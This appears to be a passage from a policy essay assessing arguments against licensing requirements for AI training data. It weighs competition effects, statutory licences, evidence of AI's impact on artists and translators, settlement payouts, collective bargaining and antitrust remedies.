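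None of this proves that Getty sued to remove competitors. It was already selling licences for machine learning before it sued, and a company can defend that business while entering a new one. Getty's archive did not make it dominant either, since it needed Nvidia's help to build the product and had to compete with Adobe from the start. The two generators show that companies can build commercial image tools without taking strangers' pictures, which Walsh's critics can also cite.

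### Why the largest companies argue for fair use

The largest companies argue for fair use, though they would be expected to support licensing if it favoured them. The technology newsletter Disconnect described a campaign by Chamber of Progress, a lobby group whose backers include Amazon, Apple, Meta and Google, to keep unlicensed training legal. The newsletter accused anti-copyright activists, who once fought the film and music industries on behalf of ordinary people, of defending some of the most exploitative companies in the world. In 2023 OpenAI and Google told the Copyright Office, as Walsh did, that existing law could handle AI.

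Walsh's claim can hold even if a licensing requirement costs the largest companies money, because the requirement can still strengthen their position. Suppose that every developer of a new image model had to pay $200 million for data. Google could pay, though it would rather not, but a startup with $100 million could not. Large companies have prepared both for having to license data and for being allowed to use it without a license. OpenAI, for example, signed deals with news publishers while it defended fair use in court.

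The objection is stronger against EFF's later statement that a licensing requirement "benefits tech monopolists". The companies seem to think they would lose more in fees than they would gain from having fewer small rivals. They know their own costs, and EFF has not explained why they would be wrong. Walsh's claim that licensing would limit competition is safer.

### Computing costs

Small firms may already be unable to afford the computing needed to train the most advanced models. If so, the price of data makes no difference to them. In *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024), Ben Cottier and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI estimated that the cost of training such models had grown 2.4-fold each year since 2016, and that the hardware and energy for GPT-4 cost about $40 million.

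Walsh's own sources partly support this. She cites *Open (For Business)* (2023), by David Gray Widder, Sarah West and Meredith Whittaker, for its warning that a model described as open is not necessarily open. *Open (For Business)* also argues that even open AI depends on computing power and other resources that a few large companies control. The Federal Trade Commission article she cites on competition lists computing power and skilled staff alongside data as things a dominant firm could withhold.

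The objection is right about frontier models, where free data would not let a small firm catch up. Below the frontier, computing is affordable. Stable Diffusion's cost $600,000, and people who adapt an existing open model spend far less. For projects of this size, having to pay even a few million dollars for data could determine whether anyone attempts them. Computing is also easier to buy than data. Anyone with a credit card can rent processors from several competing suppliers, but Westlaw headnotes have only one seller, which refused to sell them to Ross.

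### Models trained on freely usable work

A developer who cannot afford licences could train on public-domain and openly licensed works instead. For *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), Nikhil Kandpal, Brian Lester, Colin Raffel and colleagues collected eight terabytes of such text from 30 sources and trained two language models on it, each with seven billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). The models performed about as well as Meta's Llama 1 and Llama 2 models of the same size, which Meta had trained on unlicensed text with similar amounts of computation.

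Aaron Gokaslan, A. Feder Cooper, Jasmine Collins and colleagues gathered about 70 million images under Creative Commons licences, which let anyone reuse a work on stated conditions. In *CommonCanvas* (2023), they reported that people comparing the results rated the largest model trained on images from this collection about as highly as Stable Diffusion 2.

Walsh was therefore wrong to suggest that only companies with an archive or a deal could comply, since small teams can make usable models from material that is free to everyone. But the Common Pile models only matched systems that were already about two years old. Most of the Creative Commons pictures had no usable captions, so Gokaslan and colleagues generated them with another AI model, which had been trained partly on images scraped from the web. Freely usable text also includes a lot of computer code, scientific papers and old books,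 but very few recent novels. This evidence supports Walsh's prediction about variety more than her prediction about who could take part.

### Payment without permission

Walsh's argument depends heavily on developers having to find each copyright owner and ask for permission. A collective licence removes most of that work. Owners pool their rights in one organisation, which sells a single licence and distributes the money, as songwriters' societies have long done for radio. If joining is voluntary, the amateurs stay outside, and developers still have to find and ask each of them. A statutory licence also covers the amateurs, because the law grants the permission and provides a way to set the price.

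In December 2025, a committee of India's commerce ministry proposed a statutory licence that would let developers train on any work to which they had lawful access. Owners could not refuse. Developers would pay a share of their revenue to one organisation, which would pass the money on, and a government-appointed body would set the rate. Payment would begin only when a developer commercialised its system.

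This scheme would address most of the concerns Walsh raised with the Copyright Office. A startup would not have to trace copyright holders, and it would owe nothing until it had something to sell. With a 1% royalty, for example, a firm with $1 million in revenue would pay $10,000, and one with $10 billion would pay $100 million. Thomson Reuters could not have refused Ross a license under such a law.

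EFF could fairly reply that developers would be paying for something that may already be lawful without payment, and that they would pass the cost on to users. The collecting organisation would also still have to search for owners. When the United States created a blanket licence for streamed songs, the streaming services handed over about $424 million in past royalties that they had not matched to an owner. A developer working worldwide might also face a different scheme and rate in every country, which large legal departments can handle better than small ones. These problems are real, but they are much smaller than the ones Walsh described, and her prediction of concentration does not apply to a well-designed statutory licence.

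Copyright owners may resist such a licence more than developers would. The Copyright Alliance told the government to protect owners' right to choose "whether to license, or not to license", and a statutory licence takes that choice away. In 2025 the Copyright Office also preferred to let voluntary licensing develop, and suggested considering collective schemes only where the market had failed. The licensing requirement that owners are asking for in the United States would therefore let them refuse a licence, and Walsh's objection applies to it almost in full.

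## Why new rights might not pay artists, and what could help instead

A power to refuse licences helps artists only if they hold it themselves and can afford to use it. Walsh expected companies to get most of the benefit. On the EFF podcast in 2024, she described artists' trouble as part of a wider problem with automation. AI lets people produce more with less work, she said, but the gains go to whoever owns the AI, and the people who used to do the work have to find something else to sell. She understood why artists reach for copyright, but called it a "bandaid" that people use because they have nothing better.

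On that diagnosis, a remedy is good if it gets money or security to the people losing work.

### Walsh's forecast

Walsh told the Copyright Office in 2023 that there was reason to think generators were "limited by their very nature" to fairly low-quality output, because a system that emulates common patterns will mostly repeat them. That fits her expectation that the damage would fall on low-end work. She wrote that good translation required human-level understanding. On the podcast, she suggested that anyone who wanted a cheap imitation instead of a commission should try it and see.

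Generative AI has already hurt freelancers at the low end of the market. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) summarises research on online freelance platforms, where image generators significantly reduced artistic freelancers' employment and earnings, and postings for image work fell by 17%. Demand for writing and translation also fell, most sharply for short jobs. Even high-quality freelancers were harmed, which suggests that being good at routine work offers little protection. This doesn't quite refute Walsh, since highly rated freelancers may work mostly on logos and product pictures.

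*Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026) reports interviews with 30 freelancers in Bangladesh. Sixteen said AI was replacing tasks, jobs or demand, and 13 of those 16 used it themselves. One designer said a logo used to take three to five days and now takes AI 15 minutes at most.

Better-established artists report losses as well. Jiang, Taylor and Agnew (2026), in *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace*, surveyed 378 professionals, three quarters of whom live mainly from their art. Of the respondents, 54% said AI had reduced their income and 90% said it had reduced their earning opportunities. These figures probably exaggerate the damage, because the researchers recruited mostly through social media and told people what the survey was about, and 99% of the respondents disliked generative AI.

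The artists' comments are more informative about Walsh's forecast than the percentages are. Some said that publishers forbid AI while advertisers increasingly use it. Clients who discouraged it were typically worried about copyright, quality and reputation. So part of the high end of the market may be safe because buyers refuse AI, some for legal reasons that could weaken if courts approve AI training.

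### What readers prefer

Walsh's claim about inherent limits has held up least well for writing. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked 28 writers from leading US graduate programmes to produce passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 admired authors. They gave three AI models the same instructions and sample texts. For each of 30 living authors, they also fine-tuned a model (trained it further) on that author's complete works.

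Readers then compared human and AI passages without knowing which was which. The expert judges were the same 28 writers, who never judged their own work, and the general readers were 516 college graduates. The percentages below are calculated from the study's odds ratios.

| Chose the AI passage | Prompted AI | Fine-tuned AI |
|---|---|---|
| Experts, for quality | 27% | 58% |
| General readers, for quality | 57% | 70% |
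| Experts, for closeness to the author's style | 29% | 74% |
| General readers, for closeness to the author's style | 51% | 80% |

In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) report from interviews that expert writers became less confident in their taste after finding that they preferred AI passages. Fine-tuning a model and generating a novel's length of raw text cost $81 for the median author, compared with the $25,000 human writers would have charged, though someone would still have to edit that text into a book.

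These were short passages from models that are now well out of date, and nobody had to buy anything. Readers may also care who wrote a book once they know, though the evidence is mixed. In *Know Your Author* (2026), an experiment with 254 readers, labelling a short story as AI-written did not significantly lower its ratings, though a sample that size could miss a modest effect.

Walsh's argument has held up better for translation. In *AI translation of literary texts is 'fine'*, Ferstler, Podoxin and colleagues (2026) had AI agents translate the openings of 15 recent French, Polish and Japanese novels into English. Keen readers compared about 30 pages of each with the published translation. They preferred the human version in 19 of 30 comparisons, a result that could be due to chance, and in 522 of 772 when they compared short sections side by side. They correctly identified the AI version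 only 17 times out of 30, and tended to prefer the version they believed was human.

The human translators were still better, as Walsh said they would be. But a publisher only needs the AI version to be good enough for its price, and the subscriptions for the whole experiment cost $400. In 2023 EFF wrote that automated translation had mainly let people read things nobody would have paid to translate, rather than displacing translators. The fall in freelance demand makes that claim harder to defend.

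Walsh was wrong about the quality AI could reach, at least in short literary passages. It is less clear whether AI will take over the market for ambitious novels or paintings. Her mistake makes a remedy more urgent, but it doesn't make copyright a better one, except perhaps in the case Chakrabarty and colleagues stress, where a model is fine-tuned on one author's books to imitate that author. They argue that this should not be fair use. Walsh's objection about untraceable owners doesn't apply there, because anyone who trains a model on a single novelist's collected works knows whom to ask for permission.

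### How the right passes to the company

The 2023 companion post from EFF explains why the novelist might not be the one who gets to answer. Take an illustrator who draws for a large game publisher:

1. Congress gives copyright owners the right to control training.
2. The publisher adds a sentence to its standard contract that transfers the right for every picture it commissions.
3. The illustrator signs, because few other companies buy that kind of work and this one does not negotiate.
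4. The publisher trains a model on the pictures and commissions fewer of them.

The second and third steps are unnecessary for employees, since the employer owns the copyright from the start. EFF said game companies were already making voice actors begin each session by recording a waiver of any right to control AI training on their voices.

A new right may leave the artist worse off. It would stop a hobbyist from training on the pictures but still let the publisher do so, and the publisher is the one that could save on wages. In a 2025 post for EFF, Tori Noble borrowed a comparison from the writer Cory Doctorow, an adviser to the organisation. He says that giving creators more copyright is like giving a bullied child more lunch money for the bully to take. Noble used the comparison again in January 2026, in Techdirt's *Copyright Kills Competition*.

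The argument depends on artists having few buyers, so it applies well to comics, games and stock photography. It applies much less to a painter who sells prints directly to the public and would keep any new right Congress created.

### Who has received the money so far

Anthropic's settlement of authors' piracy claims in Bartz is a partial test. A court approved the $1.5 billion deal in July 2026, according to the Authors Guild's *Court Grants Final Approval of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026). Owners claimed 440,490 of the 482,460 books, a very high share for a class action (Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026)).

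The Authors Guild explains that authors and publishers of trade and university press books split the money evenly by default, so an author with one book gets about $1,500 of the roughly $3,000 paid for it. Self-published authors, and those whose rights have reverted to them, keep the full amount. Textbooks have no default split, so an author's share depends on the contract or on agreement with the publisher. PayAuthors reported in October 2026 that the textbook authors' association had complained to the judge that the dispute process favored publishers.

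The publishers took half the money here, while the bully in Doctorow's comparison takes all of it, which is evidence against the strongest version of EFF's claim. But EFF's account is about what happens when each artist faces the company alone. Here, lawyers for the authors as a group negotiated the plan under a judge's supervision, and nobody had to accept a worse share to get their next book published.

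An even split per book also gives the most money to whoever has the most books. The first instalment was about $2,200 per book, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Bartz Class Counsels says payouts on or before Nov. 15* (2026), so roughly $1,100 for the author of a single title. Bloomsbury's first payment was £7.2 million (EconoTimes, *Bloomsbury Reports £7.2 Million First Receipt From Anthropic Settlement*, 2026). The settlement covers only past copying, so it gives authors no continuing income.

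Publishers have differed in whether they ask authors before licensing their work for AI training. In November 2024 HarperCollins offered some of its authors $2,500 a title, half of a $5,000 fee, for a three-year training licence, and they were free to decline. Earlier that year the parent company of the academic publisher Taylor & Francis had sold Microsoft access to its catalogue, and scholars complained that nobody had asked them. A publisher that now asks can stop once its standard contract covers training. Few individual creators have had even that choice; the head of the Copyright Alliance, which champions licensing, said in 2024 that they had seen few licences.

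Noble's main precedent is music streaming. Google reportedly paid a single label more than $400 million, and Spotify gave the major labels a combined 18% of the company. She writes that labels often failed to share such payments with artists, who also rarely benefited from the equity. In one exception, when Warner sold its Spotify stake for about $504 million in 2018, it said that artists would get $126 million, a quarter of the proceeds and an amount Warner chose itself.

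### The case for giving artists the right anyway

An artist could accept all of this and still want the right. Half of $3,000 is better than nothing, and a novelist who can refuse has something to bargain with, even if most contracts ask her to give up that right. EFF's own example of game companies collecting waivers from voice actors suggests this, because the companies would have little reason to collect them if they thought the actors had nothing to withhold.

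Congress can also limit how far artists can sign away their rights. US law already lets authors end most transfers of copyright after 35 years, whatever the contract says, although not for work they made as employees. Congress could make a training right non-transferable from the start. A company then couldn't buy the right outright, but it could still refuse to hire artists who didn't consent to training, so those with the least bargaining power would gain the least from being able to refuse.

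A right to payment that nobody can sign away avoids this difficulty. Online radio in the United States shows how it can work. Under the statutory licence for recordings, half the royalties go to the owner, usually a label, 45% to the featured artists, and the remaining 5% to other performers. A collecting body, SoundExchange, pays the performers directly, without the money passing through the label. This differs considerably from Noble's streaming examples, mainly because the law, rather than a recording contract, fixes the performers' share.

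A fixed share paid directly to artists is the best answer to the lunch-money argument. EFF has shown that companies will often end up with a right that artists can sell, but it has not shown that they would end up with this share. The payments could still be small. If developers paid $1 billion a year and half of it were split equally among a million artists, each would get $500 a year, which would help but would not replace a lost job.

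Some copyright scholars share Walsh's doubts. Micaela Mantegna's *ARTificial* argues that copyright is the wrong policy tool for generative AI. Carys Craig warns of a "copyright trap" in the Canadian Bar Association's *Dr. Carys Craig on generative AI*.

### Collective bargaining

Walsh said on the podcast that artists' best tool was "banding together to negotiate with collective power", but that it was "not a good enough tool at this point". The 2023 Hollywood writers' strike supports both points.

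The Writers Guild of America proposed that AI material should not replace a writer or count as source material for an adaptation. It also argued that AI output has no copyright. EFF admired the proposal because it targeted the studios' motive for replacing writers. A studio that used an AI script would save a writer's fee but lose control of the script, and it values that control far more than the savings.

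The contract that ended the strike gave writers much of this. AI cannot be a credited writer, and its output is not source material. Without the second rule, a studio could have a model write a rough draft and then hire a writer at the lower rate for adapting or rewriting someone else's work. Studios must also tell writers when they give them AI-generated material, and cannot force writers to use AI. The Guild did not win a ban on training, and only reserved the right to argue that training on members' scripts breaks the contract or the law.

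Actors' 2023 film and television contract requires consent and pay for digital replicas, which are computer copies of a performer's voice or appearance. In July 2025 video game performers ended a strike of almost a year with a contract that requires consent and disclosure for replicas and lets performers suspend consent during a strike. EFF's example of the recorded waiver involved these same workers. Their union won them a say over replicas that they could not get individually, without any change in copyright law.

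However, the unions still support copyright enforcement alongside bargaining. In December 2024 the Writers Guild urged the major studios to sue companies that had trained AI on members' work. The Guild had to ask the studios because they own most of the scripts. Its western branch later backed copyright enforcement in its brief in the Ross case. When Disney and Universal sued Midjourney in June 2025, they sued over their characters, and any damages would go to the studios. Screenwriters' rights passed to the studios long ago, as EFF predicted would happen with new rights, but their union still thinks enforcement is worthwhile.

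Bargaining also reaches too few people. In the survey by Jiang and colleagues, 38% of the visual artists worked in an industry with organised labour, but only 12% belonged to a labour organisation. More than half felt that AI had weakened their individual bargaining power.

### Antitrust and freelancers

Many of the rest are freelancers, and US antitrust law makes it risky for them to organise. Employees can agree on the wages they will accept because the law exempts unions. But if 50 self-employed illustrators agree not to draw a book cover for less than $800, or not to sign contracts with an AI clause, a court may treat them as 50 businesses fixing prices.

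The exemption may be wider than that. In 2022 a federal appeals court applied it to jockeys in Puerto Rico who were independent contractors, because their dispute was about pay for their labour. The same year, the European Commission issued guidelines that let many self-employed people without staff bargain collectively. A bill introduced in the US House in 2023 would have let small-scale musicians negotiate jointly with streaming services and AI developers. Changes like these would fit Walsh's argument, because they would strengthen collective bargaining, which she prefers, without restricting what anyone may analyse or draw.

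Larger collectives can themselves harm competition. Public Knowledge's *From AI to Antitrust* points out that ASCAP and BMI, which license songs for many thousands of songwriters and publishers, operate under antitrust settlements because they used their copyrights anticompetitively. An exemption for freelancers would need limits on how large their collectives could grow or on whom they could bargain with.

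The other antitrust route is to weaken the buyers. Walsh's texts on generative AI describe the harm that concentrated companies do, but Noble explicitly calls for action. Her 2025 post for EFF says stronger antitrust rules and enforcement would be a much better solution than licensing. With more buyers, the illustrator in the example could turn to another one, which would make the third step less likely.

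A US court accepted similar reasoning in 2022, when it stopped Penguin Random House from buying Simon & Schuster because the merger would probably have reduced authors' advances. The case was about books with advances of at least $250,000, so it protected authors who were already doing well. In December 2025, the European Commission began investigating Google's use of publishers' content for AI, according to ICLE, a research centre on law and economics. A decision against Google would help publishers first, and their writers would still depend on their contracts for a share.

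Antitrust is therefore a good but slow complement to bargaining. It can keep several companies competing for an illustrator's work, but it doesn't help the illustrator if all of them would rather use a generator.

### Support outside the market

In her 2023 analysis for EFF, Walsh wrote that society does not support people who are automated out of a job. Her long-term answer is "Kitopia", where their basic needs are met and people have the leisure to make art whether or not anyone buys it. She does not say what programme would achieve this or who would pay.

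Ireland has tried something close to it. From 2022 it paid 2,000 artists and arts workers €325 a week for three years, at a total of about €34 million a year. Most were chosen by lottery from the eligible applicants. The $1,500 that a typical author receives per book from the Anthropic settlement would cover roughly four weeks of the Irish payment. The Irish artists did not have to own a copyright, find a publisher or prove that a model had trained on their work, though most still depended on the lottery. A later government could also end the payments more easily than it could take away a property right.
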